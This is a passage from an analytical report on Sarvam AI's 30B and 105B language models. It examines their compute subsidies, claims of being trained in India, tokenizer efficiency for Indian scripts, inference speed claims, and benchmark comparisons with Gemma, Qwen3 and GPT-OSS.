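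|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 190,000 | 620,000 | 810,000 | 4.5% |
| 20% | 320,000 | 1.03 million | 1.35 million | 7.5% |
| 10% | 640,000 | 2.06 million | 2.7 million | 15% |

Including the output table, which the basic estimates omit, would raise the totals by just under a fifth.

The evidence on the size of the allocation is mixed. Dividing the Rs 246.71 crore bill by 17.9 million GPU-hours gives Rs 138, or about $1.50, per GPU-hour before the subsidy. This is a believable price for a large, long booking, which supports the six-month figure. However, ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of only 9.3 million GPU-hours for all 237 projects the Mission had approved by August 2026, about half of what Sarvam alone would have received under that figure.

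The lower figure seems too low to be a complete total. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint, which found that the Mission had committed Rs 12.75 billion in computing subsidies by October. Spread over 9.3 million hours, that would be almost Rs 1,400 per hour, ten times the full price of Sarvam's GPUs. The count may leave out the large allocations to model developers. But even 9.3 million hours would have been enough for both pre-training runs, at any utilisation in the table, if Sarvam had received all of them.

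Sarvam's actual GPU use must have been well above the estimates for pre-training. Its trial runs with different training mixtures took GPU time. When a GPU breaks down or training becomes unstable during a large run, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work since then. Rented GPUs also add to the bill while idle.

Generating text also takes a lot of GPU time, which the operation count understates. In training, a GPU can process thousands of tokens at once, but a model generates text one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Suppose Sarvam generated a trillion tokens of synthetic text using a model with 10 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, this would take 2 × 10^22 operations, only 2% of the pre-training total. But at 2% utilisation it would take about 280,000 GPU-hours,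 a third of the estimated pre-training time. Reinforcement learning also takes more GPU time than its operation count suggests, because the model generates many long answers to each task.

Sarvam also used the Mission's support for more than these two models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, said it had produced the 105B "and a few other models", according to webindia123. No public record shows how many computing hours each model took. The available records show that Sarvam had ample computing power to train both models from scratch, but they don't prove that it did.

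### Which models count as Indian

A definition of an Indian model has to settle how much foreign material it allows. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, propose three tiers as part of a wider survey of benchmark results:

- **Tier 1, fully indigenous:** an Indian organisation trained the model from scratch, on computing hardware in India or under Indian control, with a significant share of Indian-sourced data.
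- **Tier 2, India-led with global components:** an Indian organisation developed the model but may have used foreign cloud computing, foreign training software or a mixture of global and Indian data.
- **Tier 3, India-adapted:** an Indian organisation fine-tuned or otherwise adapted a foreign base model.

They place Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B in Tier 1 because Sarvam trained both from scratch on "internally curated datasets" at Yotta's Shakti H100 cluster in India. Sarvam-M, which started from Mistral Small, would fall into Tier 3. Their own example of that tier is Varya, a video generator that the Indian company Avataar AI distilled from an Alibaba model by training Varya to reproduce what that model does.

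Agarwal and Jain cite Sarvam's own release text for its place in Tier 1, so their classification adds little independent evidence. They are more cautious about BharatGen's Param2, which they put in Tier 1 only provisionally until someone verifies the criteria. Agarwal and Jain both work for the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs the Aadhaar identity system and which the Press Information Bureau lists as a Sarvam partner. This connection is a reason to check their classification against other evidence, though it doesn't make the classification wrong.

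Hardware is the easiest criterion to support. Sarvam was reportedly allocated 4,096 H100 GPUs from Yotta, and NVIDIA says a similar number of GPUs were used for training. These accounts are consistent, though outsiders can't check them against the training logs.

The data criterion is the hardest to check. Agarwal and Jain acknowledge that "significant share" is a qualitative term and that applying it precisely would require training details that developers often keep private. "Internally curated" means only that Sarvam selected the text, which could still be mostly American web pages. Sarvam hasn't published what share of the text was in Indian languages.

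The tiers also overlap. Tier 2 features foreign training software, such as the NVIDIA libraries that Sarvam used, and a mixture of data sources, but the Tier 1 definition does not exclude either. Sarvam's models meet the wording of both tiers. They are clearly not Tier 3, because Sarvam trained its own weights.

### From scratch, part by part

The Apache 2.0 licence applies to what Sarvam published, and much of what went into the models remains private:

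| Part | Where it came from | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sarvam, from random values by its own account | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Design | Sarvam's combination of components that others had published | Yes, with the weights |
| Pre-training text | Web pages, code and other sources, plus synthetic text | No |
| Fine-tuning examples | Prompts partly from open datasets, answers produced by Sarvam | No |
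| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Mathematics, programming, science, search and tool use | No |
| Training code | Sarvam's own system and NVIDIA's libraries | Sarvam's part is private |
| Chips | NVIDIA H100s in an Indian data centre | Not applicable |

The weights give outsiders some evidence on whether Sarvam started from scratch. A developer who fine-tunes a model normally keeps its structure, including the number of layers. Sarvam 30B has 19 layers, compared with 48 in the similarly sized Qwen model, and it uses experts, which Gemma and Mistral Small don't have. Sarvam therefore can't have made it by ordinary fine-tuning of any of these models. Sarvam could have cut down or rearranged another company's model before training it further, but it would have had little reason to do so if it then trained on 16 trillion tokens.

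The synthetic text is harder to trace. Sarvam has not named the models that wrote its synthetic pre-training text or the fine-tuning answers it produced internally. Those answers could have come from its own models or from a foreign open-weight model running on its GPUs. Before 2026, its most capable published language model was Sarvam-M. If Sarvam-M or another model with a foreign base wrote some of the text, the new models learned partly from that model's output, even though they share none of its weights. This would contradict Kumar's statement that there was "no data dependency", but not the claim that the models were trained from scratch.

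The claim to independence is weakest on chips. The data centre is in India, but its chips, the hardest part to replace, come from abroad. The Mission's suppliers offer hardware from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, AWS and Google, all American companies, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). NVIDIA, which had already helped build Sarvam's models, became a strategic investor in the company in August 2026, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. The Press Information Bureau nevertheless describes Sarvam's technology, including its computing infrastructure, as developed "end-to-end within the country".

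Developers depend on these chips most when they train a new model. After training, anyone with suitable hardware can run the weights, and Sarvam can't withdraw the Apache licence from people who comply with its terms. An Indian hospital or ministry could store a copy on its own computers, fine-tune it and keep using it even if Sarvam closed down.

The same user couldn't reproduce the model or search its training text for private information, copyrighted books or benchmark questions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for OLMo, one of the models in Sarvam's launch comparison, which makes this kind of inspection possible. Sarvam's release is about as open as those of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also publish weights but not their full training data.

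Agarwal and Jain suggest that developers who receive substantial public computing support should have to report scores on a minimum set of benchmarks, describe the conditions of each test, and submit to some independent testing. This would help users judge the models, but the government would have to require a separate disclosure to establish where the training data came from.

### The argument over sovereign models

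In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs models for other businesses on GPUs in India. Its catalogue includes Sarvam 105B and models from Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). The Chinese models drew an online backlash because Sarvam was one of the main advocates of Indian independence in AI, as Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports.

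Kumar replied that the service runs on "GPUs we have privately procured, without any government support". Krishnan said the ministry saw no misuse of the Mission's support, though he based this partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry. If both are right, Sarvam didn't divert the subsidy. The dispute still raised the more general question of why India should pay to train its own models if its companies can run good foreign ones at home.

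Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues that India should train its own models. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Raghavan warns that reliance on foreign AI could turn India into a "digital colony" and stresses the need for AI that works by voice and in Indian languages. In Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), Raghavan calls for investment in domestic models, computing power and talent. Raghavan has an obvious commercial interest in this view, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

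Control matters most in sensitive work. In October 2026 Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry to build AI applications for military operations, training and decision support, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). A ministry that uses a foreign model can inspect its weights, but researchers can't yet tell from the weights everything a model learned or how it will behave in every situation. If the model was trained in India, the ministry can at least question the people who chose the training text and ask them to change it.

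Training models in India reduces dependence on foreign model developers but increases dependence on NVIDIA. A foreign developer can stop publishing its weights or adopt a stricter licence, leaving Indian users with models that slowly go out of date. An Indian developer protects against this only if it can keep training new models, which takes many more foreign chips than running existing ones.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to how the Mission spends its money. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, estimates that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the Mission's budget. Sahdev argues that computing power gets cheaper every year without public help, so a subsidy mostly speeds up access by a few years and pays for GPUs that soon become outdated. Sahdev would put data first, because India doesn't make the chips and its advantage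 is its many languages. Good collections of speech and text in Indian languages would keep their value, and developers could use them both to train new models and to adapt foreign ones.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept that supporting foundation models is a legitimate national priority, but they object to concentrating that support in a few companies. By ThePrint's count, model developers received 83% of the Mission's computing subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8%. The two argue that an AI industry also needs chips, data, security products and applications, and that funding many small experiments would do more to create one than backing a few chosen companies.

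The availability of strong foreign models adds to the critics' case. Krishnan, who defends the training programme, said that government departments use open-weight models because they keep data in the country. A Chinese model on an Indian server does this as well as an Indian one. Adaptation can also make a model much better at Indian languages, as it did for Sarvam-M. To justify the extra cost, a model trained from scratch in India has to offer something that adaptation can't, such as full control over its training text or a vocabulary designed for Indian scripts.

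The skills of the people who trained it are probably the best candidate. A team that has only fine-tuned other companies' models has never had to choose a pre-training data mixture, keep thousands of GPUs working together or rescue an unstable run. An $11 million subsidy is a modest price for that experience if the team stays in India and uses it again. The ministry is now supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model, nearly ten times the size of Sarvam 105B.

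## What Indian-language text costs to process

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, whether the token holds a whole English word or a third of an Odia letter. A tokenizer that uses fewer tokens for Indian scripts can therefore make a model faster and cheaper for Indian users, even if its answers are no better. Sarvam says its tokenizer does this for all 22 scheduled languages, and it has also published speed measurements for Sarvam 30B.

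### How a tokenizer breaks up words

Most developers make tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. They start with a vocabulary of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of writing, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. In English text, "t" and "h" merge early, then "th" and "e", and eventually most common words become single tokens.

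An English letter takes one byte, but a character in an Indian script takes three. The program that builds the tokenizer needs two merges to turn an Odia character into one token, and it makes them only if its text sample contains enough Odia. Otherwise the tokenizer falls back on bytes and uses three tokens for each character. In *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, Shravan (2026) found no Odia tokens in the vocabulary of Mistral's tokenizer, which Sarvam-M inherited. That tokenizer splits a six-word sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" into 99 tokens. Shravan's own tokenizer has a vocabulary of the same size, but 725 of its entries are Odia, and it needs 21 tokens for the same sentence. Santali and Manipuri are even more likely to be split into bytes because each has its own script (Ol Chiki and Meitei Mayek) and little text online.

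Giving a language a larger share of a tokenizer's training sample doesn't always help. Before merging, the training program splits the sample into words, and no merge can cross a split. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) shows that a common splitting rule accepts only letters as parts of a word. Indian scripts write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, so the rule cuts the word at each one. Raising the share of Nepali in the sample from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by only 1.7% under this rule, compared with 33.9% under a corrected one. Under the faulty rule, Hindi also can't average fewer than 3.3 tokens per word. Sarvam's tokenizer averages far fewer, so it can't have this fault.

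### Sarvam's tokenizer against others

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is its fertility:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

Shravan measured it on 2,009 sentences that professional translators had put into many languages. Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B share one tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | English | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu | Punjabi | Odia | Mean of 11 Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
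| Sarvam 30B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 2.32 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 2.83 | 2.82 | 4.83 | 2.70 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.22 | 1.64 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 6.79 | 3.10 |
| Mistral, Sarvam-M | 1.27 | 1.94 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 18.18 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3 | 1.26 | 4.75 | 10.00 | 11.35 | 7.76 | 13.60 | 9.36 |

Sarvam needs the fewest tokens per word on average, but its advantage varies widely by language and competitor. Gemma 3 is just as efficient in Hindi and Tamil, while in Odia it needs almost two and a half times as many tokens as Sarvam. Sarvam reported in 2024 that foreign tokenizers needed four to eight tokens per word, but the best of them now need fewer in the more widely spoken Indian languages.

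*Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano* (Benki, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) also found a match with Gemma on different texts, with Sarvam 30B and Gemma 3 having the same fertility to four decimal places in Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Both vocabularies have about 262,000 entries. Two companies working separately would be very unlikely to get these results, so Sarvam probably started from Gemma's vocabulary and replaced some entries with pieces of Odia, Punjabi, Telugu and other scripts. Sarvam knew Gemma well from building its translation model on it, and Google DeepMind reported at the time that Sarvam wanted better tokenizer support for Manipuri, Santali and Kashmiri. Borrowing a vocabulary would not contradict Sarvam's claim that it trained the models from scratch, because a tokenizer contains none of a model's trained parameters.

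The largest gains are in the rarest scripts. In *indictok-256k*, the developer vivekvar compared tokenizers on all 22 of India's scheduled languages. Sarvam's averaged 2.45 tokens per word and reached 3.93 in its worst language, while Gemma 3's averaged 3.38 and reached 12.13. vivekvar was promoting a rival tokenizer, which averaged 2.12, and so had no reason to favor Sarvam. Benki and colleagues also report that the tokenizer they built for the Indian company Gnani.ai beats Sarvam's by 17.5% in Tamil and Telugu. Sarvam's claim to outperform other open tokenizers therefore holds against those of widely used general models, but not against every tokenizer specialized for Indian languages.

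Fertility is a poor way to compare languages, because they pack different amounts of meaning into a word. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) instead divides the number of tokens in each translated sentence by the number in its English original. For Hindi, this ratio is 1.31 with Sarvam's tokenizer and 1.57 with GPT-4o's, which OpenAI used as the basis for GPT-OSS's tokenizer. The ratios are 1.43 and 5.01 for Odia, 1.81 and 13.72 for Santali, and 2.50 and 3.07 for Manipuri in Bengali script. Google's newer Gemma 4 still needs many more tokens for the rarest scripts than for English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026), which used different texts, reports ratios of 4.92 for Santali and 7.59 for Manipuri in Meitei Mayek.

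Sarvam's advantage nearly disappears in romanized text. On social media posts in Hinglish, Arimbur and colleagues counted 1.53 tokens per word for Sarvam and 1.61 for GPT-4o, a difference of 5%. For ten of the eleven Indian languages they tested, Sarvam's tokenizer needs 9% to 37% more tokens for text in Latin letters than for the same text in its native script. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports an 84% increase for another Indian tokenizer, Gnani.ai's, but its test used a formal, automatic transliteration that few people would type.

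About a fifth of Sarvam's vocabulary contains Indian-script text, which leaves less room for pieces of computer code. Shravan found that, on three sets of programming and mathematics problems, Sarvam's tokenizer needed 13% to 21% more tokens than Shravan's own.

### The cost of a 100-word reply

Suppose two models write the same 100-word reply, one with a fertility of 2, close to that of Sarvam's tokenizer in Odia, and the other with a fertility of 5, close to that of Gemma 3's. Assume that both take 15 milliseconds per token, the limit NVIDIA and Sarvam set when tuning Sarvam 30B for voice calls, and cost Rs 60 per million output tokens, the November 2026 price of Sarvam 105B.

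| | Fertility 2 | Fertility 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 500 |
| Time to write the reply | 3 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Price of one reply | Rs 0.012 | Rs 0.03 |
| Price of a million replies | Rs 12,000 | Rs 30,000 |
| Replies that fit in 65,536 tokens | 327 | 131 |

The price of a single reply hardly matters, but on a phone call, taking 7.5 seconds instead of 3 could prevent the system from keeping up with normal speech.

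Reasoning in English can shrink the relative gap. If both models first write 1,000 tokens of reasoning in English, the totals become 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, and the second model uses only 25% more tokens. The tokenizer therefore matters most in short exchanges with little reasoning, and for models that reason in an Indian language.

Arimbur and colleagues estimate the monthly bill for a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats. Sarvam 105B would cost about Rs 3,600 in English and Rs 5,100 in Odia, while OpenAI's GPT-5 mini would cost Rs 9,400 and Rs 47,300. GPT-5 mini is 2.6 times as expensive in English because its price per token is higher. In Odia it is about nine times as expensive because its tokenizer also splits the same text into more tokens than Sarvam's does. The researchers assume conversations of equal length and do not account for the quality of the answers.

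### Sarvam's speed measurements

Sarvam AI mostly reports throughput, the number of tokens a GPU produces per second across all its users. A server can raise its throughput by handling more users at once, but each then gets a slower reply. To make its comparison on the H100 fair, the company therefore measured throughput at the same speed per user.

| Hardware | Reported gain for Sarvam 30B | Baseline |
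|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3 to 6 times the throughput | Qwen3 |
| L40S, a cheaper data-centre GPU | 1.5 to 3 times the throughput | Not named in the text |
| MacBook Pro M3 | 20% to 40% more tokens per second | Not named in the text |
| Indian-language output, tokenizer included | Up to 10 times | Presumably Qwen3 |

The Qwen3 model is presumably the 30-billion-parameter one from Sarvam's benchmark table. The baselines for the L40S and the laptop are less clear. Sarvam attributes both gains to its optimised software, so it may have compared Sarvam 30B with the same model running on unoptimised software. In that case, those two results don't measure the model's speed against a rival's.

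### What the custom software does

NVIDIA describes the software work in more detail. Its baseline is Sarvam 30B running on H100s with SGLang, a free program for serving language models.

NVIDIA and Sarvam first fused kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on the GPU, such as a multiplication. Each kernel takes time to start, reads its data from memory and writes the result back. A fused kernel performs several operations without the reads and writes between them. This cut the time one layer took to process its share of the prompts by about a quarter, from 3,432 to 2,575 microseconds. More than 90% of the saving came from two minor steps, choosing the experts and preparing the queries and keys for attention. The experts' own calculations, which took the most time, were almost as slow as before.

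The second improvement was in scheduling, which decides what the GPU works on next. Reading a prompt keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer token by token leaves them mostly waiting for memory. SGLang normally alternates between these two stages. Running both in the same batch raised throughput by 15%, because one stage could use resources that the other left idle, but users in the middle of an answer may wait slightly longer for each token.

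The third was to separate the stages, with one GPU processing prompts and another generating answers, so that a long new prompt can't delay another user's answer. Compressed to 8 bits per parameter, Sarvam 30B fits on one GPU, so each GPU held a full copy and the two no longer had to exchange data in every layer. NVIDIA reports that each user's answer arrived 1.5 times as fast as in the baseline.

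NVIDIA credits the software with doubling the speed on H100s. Moving to the newer Blackwell GPUs and compressing the parameters to 4 bits doubled it again. The fourfold gain NVIDIA reports therefore comes partly from better hardware.

### Where the advantage over Qwen3 comes from

NVIDIA's results can be used to estimate roughly how much of Sarvam's 3-to-6-fold gain on the H100 comes from software and how much from the model's design. Sarvam's measurements exclude the separation of reading prompts from writing responses, so only the software gains from kernels and scheduling apply, and these multiply to about 1.5. Dividing 3 to 6 by 1.5 leaves a factor of 2 to 4 for the model's design. This is approximate because the two companies may have tested different workloads, and the kernel timings cover only the reading of prompts. The result also depends on how well Sarvam tuned the software for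 Qwen3, which it does not describe.

The difference in active parameters can explain only a small part of that factor, because the Qwen model has about 3 billion, 1.25 times as many as Sarvam 30B. Sarvam's fewer layers and smaller KV cache probably matter more. With a prompt of 28,000 tokens, each conversation takes about 0.5 GiB of cache in Sarvam 30B and 2.6 GiB in the Qwen design, so a GPU running Sarvam can serve more people at once. Sarvam's gains on the L40S were indeed larger for prompts of this length. The voice-call traffic NVIDIA modelled had prompts of about 3,600 tokens, for which a small cache helps less.

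The tokenizer accounts for the increase to 10 times. Qwen3 needs 3.4 times as many tokens per Hindi word as Sarvam 30B, and multiplying this by the lower end of the H100 range gives 10. The claim is therefore plausible, but the comparison is unusually favourable to Sarvam because Qwen3 is so inefficient in Indian scripts. The tokenizer would give Sarvam no advantage over Gemma 3 in Hindi. Benki and colleagues' figures imply a factor of only 1.25 in Hindi and 1.9 in Telugu against Qwen 3.5, which was already available when Sarvam published its results.

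Speed may also rise less than the drop in tokens suggests. In *MUTANT*, Rana and colleagues (2026) describe a new tokenizer for Indian languages that uses 39.5% fewer tokens per word than the one in Meta's Llama 4. If speed depended only on the number of tokens, throughput should have risen by 65%, but they report a rise of 44%.

### What users of the public weights get

Anyone who downloads Sarvam 30B gets the full benefit of its tokenizer, small cache and few layers, because these are part of the model. They are less certain to get the software gains, because Sarvam's release text directs users to standard programs such as vLLM and SGLang and does not mention publishing its custom kernels. SGLang users can turn on mixed batches and separate the two stages themselves, but this takes expertise.

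Standard software did not support the model immediately. QuantTrio's *sarvam-30b-AWQ*, a third-party compressed version, comes with a patch for vLLM 0.15.0. The cloud company Vultr later ran the original weights on unmodified vLLM 0.18.0, according to its guide *How to Deploy Sarvam 30b on NVIDIA GPUs*. The guide's instructions split the model across eight Blackwell GPUs, although NVIDIA found that using one was most efficient. A customer who follows the guide could therefore get much less from each GPU than NVIDIA did.

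Sarvam's laptop measurement used a 4-bit format called MXFP4 and its own optimised software. The laptop version it offers for download, *sarvam-30b-gguf*, uses a different 4-bit format and runs on the free program llama.cpp, so the gain of 20% to 40% may not apply to it.

Vultr, an outside company, measured speed in its load test, but it used different GPUs, so its results can't confirm Sarvam's ratios. Confirming them would require testing Sarvam 30B and Qwen3 on the same H100 with the same standard software, and no outsider appears to have published such a test. The evidence for the tokenizer is much stronger because several outsiders, including competitors, have measured it and broadly agree.

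## Sarvam's own scores against Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Sarvam's evidence for how well its models handle general knowledge, mathematics and programming is a set of benchmark scores it published with the weights in March 2026. The scores support part of the launch claim. Sarvam 30B clearly beats Gemma 27B. It comes close to Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, but trails each of them on more benchmarks than it leads.

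### What the benchmarks ask

| Benchmark | Task |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with up to ten options each |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions that are hard even with a search engine |
| AIME | Solve problems from an American school mathematics competition |
| LiveCodeBench | Write programs that solve recent coding-contest problems |
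| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real fault in an existing software project |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web through many searches |
| Tau2 | Help a simulated airline, retail or telecoms customer while following company rules |
| Arena Hard | Answer difficult user requests, which an LLM judge compares with another model's answers |

Sarvam's tables also include older and easier tests: MMLU, Math500 (competition mathematics), and HumanEval and MBPP (short Python programs). HMMT and Beyond AIME are two more sets of hard mathematics problems.

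Many of these benchmarks are small, so luck affects the scores. AIME has 30 problems a year and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a comparison of reasoning settings. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which OpenAI had people check for unclear descriptions and faulty grading, as it explains in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly

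1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is about 6 points either way for a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, 13 points for 85% on AIME, and 4 points for 34% on SWE-bench Verified. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Even so, a lead of two or three points on AIME or GPQA Diamond is weak evidence that one model is better.

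### Sarvam 30B row by row

The table shows all 15 benchmarks on which Sarvam AI compares the 30B with other models in its release text.

| Benchmark | Sarvam 30B | Gemma 27B | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 97.0 | 87.4 | 97.6 | 94.2 |
| HumanEval | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 92.7 | 81.8 | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | 85.1 | 81.2 | 88.4 | 85.3 |
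| MMLU-Pro | 80.0 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| Arena Hard v2 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | – | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0 or 88.3 | – | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 73.3 | – | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 74.2 | – | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Beyond AIME | 58.3 | – | 61.0 | 46.0 |
| BrowseComp | 35.5 | – | 2.9 | 28.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.0 | – | 22.0 | 34.0 |
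| Tau2 | 45.7 | – | 47.7 | 48.7 |
| **Sarvam 30B ahead in** | | 6 of 7 | 5 or 6 of 15 | 6 of 15, 1 tie |

The uncertain count against Qwen comes from two conflicting AIME scores that Sarvam published for its own model.

Gemma is not a reasoning model, which helps explain why Sarvam 30B's lead over it varies by benchmark. The lead is largest, at 42 points, on LiveCodeBench, where it helps to work through a problem before writing the program. It is only 4 points on MMLU, which depends more on recalling facts, and Gemma is a point ahead on Arena Hard, where the judge considers the quality of the whole reply. Sarvam 30B beats the Mistral model, which is not a reasoning model either, in six of seven rows.

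Sarvam 30B's results against the other reasoning models are mixed. It leads OLMo in nine of the 12 table rows that have scores for both, but it leads Nemotron in only five of 15. It leads GLM 4.7 Flash, which Sarvam added to the table after the launch, in only three and ties it in one.

Many of the gaps are small, which a count of wins doesn't show. The median gap is about one point in Qwen's favour and 0.2 points in GPT-OSS-20B's. Eight of the rows cover mathematics and writing new code, the skills in the launch comparison. Sarvam 30B beats Qwen in three of the eight, or four with its higher AIME score, and beats GPT-OSS-20B in four, so "competitive" is a fair description of its results in those skills.

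Sarvam 30B is weaker on science and open-ended requests. On GPQA Diamond, it trails Qwen by 7 points and GPT-OSS-20B by 5. On Arena Hard, it trails them by 23 and 14. Sarvam AI's model card also includes two benchmarks that the release text leaves out. On Writing Bench, which tests longer writing, Sarvam 30B scores 78.7, compared with 85.0 for Qwen and 79.1 for GPT-OSS-20B. On MILU, a knowledge test in Indian languages, it beats Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B but trails Qwen by 6 points. With both included, Sarvam 30B beats Qwen in five or six of 17 comparisons.

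### The two AIME scores

Sarvam 30B's score on AIME 2025 without tools is 80.0 in the release text's table but 88.3 in the text below it. The higher number also appears in the model card and in Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B (Deprecated)*, the documentation for the hosted version. The score with tools is 96.7 in all of these places.

More of Sarvam's pages give the 30B's AIME score as 88.3 than as 80.0, but someone may have copied the higher score from the 105B's results. Sarvam 105B also scores 88.3 without tools and 96.7 with them, and the release text describes the two models' results in almost the same words. The 105B leads the 30B by 11 to 13 points in the other three competition rows. A score of 80.0 would give it an 8-point lead on AIME, which fits that pattern better than a tie.

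The difference affects whether Sarvam 30B beats Qwen's 85.0, but not whether it beats GPT-OSS-20B's 91.7. It amounts to only two or three of the 30 problems. The 88.3, at least, must be an average over several attempts, because in a single attempt 26 correct answers give 86.7 and 27 give 90.0. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the score, but the set of problems is still small.

The model could use up to 65,536 tokens in these tests, but Sarvam's hosted service limits each reply to 4,096 tokens on the Starter plan and 8,192 on the Pro plan, according to its documentation. The service also uses low reasoning effort unless the customer changes the setting. On a hard problem, the model could reach the Starter limit before it begins its answer.

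### Where the rivals' scores come from

Sarvam seems to have taken many of its rivals' scores from other companies' publications. This is common and saves computation, but it means two scores in the same row can come from different test conditions.

Sarvam's scores for Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, AIME, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified are identical to those in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which had already compared both with NVIDIA's own model. NVIDIA used the developers' own scores where it could, then results from Artificial Analysis, and otherwise ran tests itself. Sarvam's figures for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond, AIME and MMLU also match OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) at the highest of three reasoning settings, so on these benchmarks Sarvam compared its model with GPT-OSS-20B at its strongest setting.

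On SWE-bench Verified, Sarvam's table shows Sarvam 30B and GPT-OSS-20B tied at 34.0, but OpenAI reports 60.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. The 34.0 matches a run in which NVIDIA used OpenHands, a general-purpose harness that lets a model read files, edit code and run tests. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) investigates why outsiders got such low scores. OpenAI had trained the model with specific tools and a message format that the usual harnesses don't provide. In published logs of the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the model called one missing editing tool 860 times. When Mavrin built a harness with the tools and format used in training, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.4, nearly matching OpenAI's figure.

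With a suitable harness, GPT-OSS-20B leads Sarvam 30B by 26 points. Sarvam 30B's 34.0 might also rise in a better harness, but Sarvam trained the model and presumably knew which tools suited it. A developer who uses GPT-OSS-20B in an ordinary coding program may still get results closer to 34 than to 60. For that developer the tie could be realistic, although it doesn't show that the models are equally capable.

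On Arena Hard, the discrepancy makes Sarvam 30B look weaker against its competitors. Sarvam's table gives Qwen 72.1 and GPT-OSS-20B 62.9, while NVIDIA reports 57.8 and 48.6. Alibaba reports 56.0 for its Qwen model in *Qwen3 30B A3B Thinking 2507*. By NVIDIA's numbers, Sarvam 30B's 49.0 would put it level with GPT-OSS-20B instead of 14 points behind. Sarvam may have run this test itself with a different LLM judge, which can change every score. But its 67.7 for Nemotron matches NVIDIA's figure, so the row may mix results from different judges.

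The four-point lead over Qwen on LiveCodeBench is also doubtful. The benchmark's organisers keep adding problems, and developers test on problems from different periods. Alibaba measured its 66.0 on problems from February to May 2025. NVIDIA labels the same 66.0 as August 2024 to May 2025, and Sarvam gives no dates. The choice of period can affect a score as much as the choice of model. For DeepSeek R1's May 2025 version, Alibaba reports 68.7 on the shorter period in *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507 FP8*, while Sarvam lists 73.3.

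Sarvam 30B's largest lead over Qwen is on BrowseComp, where Qwen scores 2.9. That score may come from Z.ai's table in *GLM 4.7 Flash NVFP4*, which gives Qwen 2.29 but matches Sarvam's scores for GPT-OSS-20B and GLM 4.7 Flash. A score so close to zero suggests that Qwen could not use the search tools properly or had not been trained for this kind of task. Sarvam included web search in its reinforcement learning. Sarvam 30B's lead is probably real for someone who wants a ready-made search agent, but it is weak evidence that the model is better at reasoning.

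After these corrections, Sarvam 30B still trails both rivals on most rows. GPT-OSS-20B gains a clear win on SWE-bench Verified and may lose one on Arena Hard.

### Sarvam 105B

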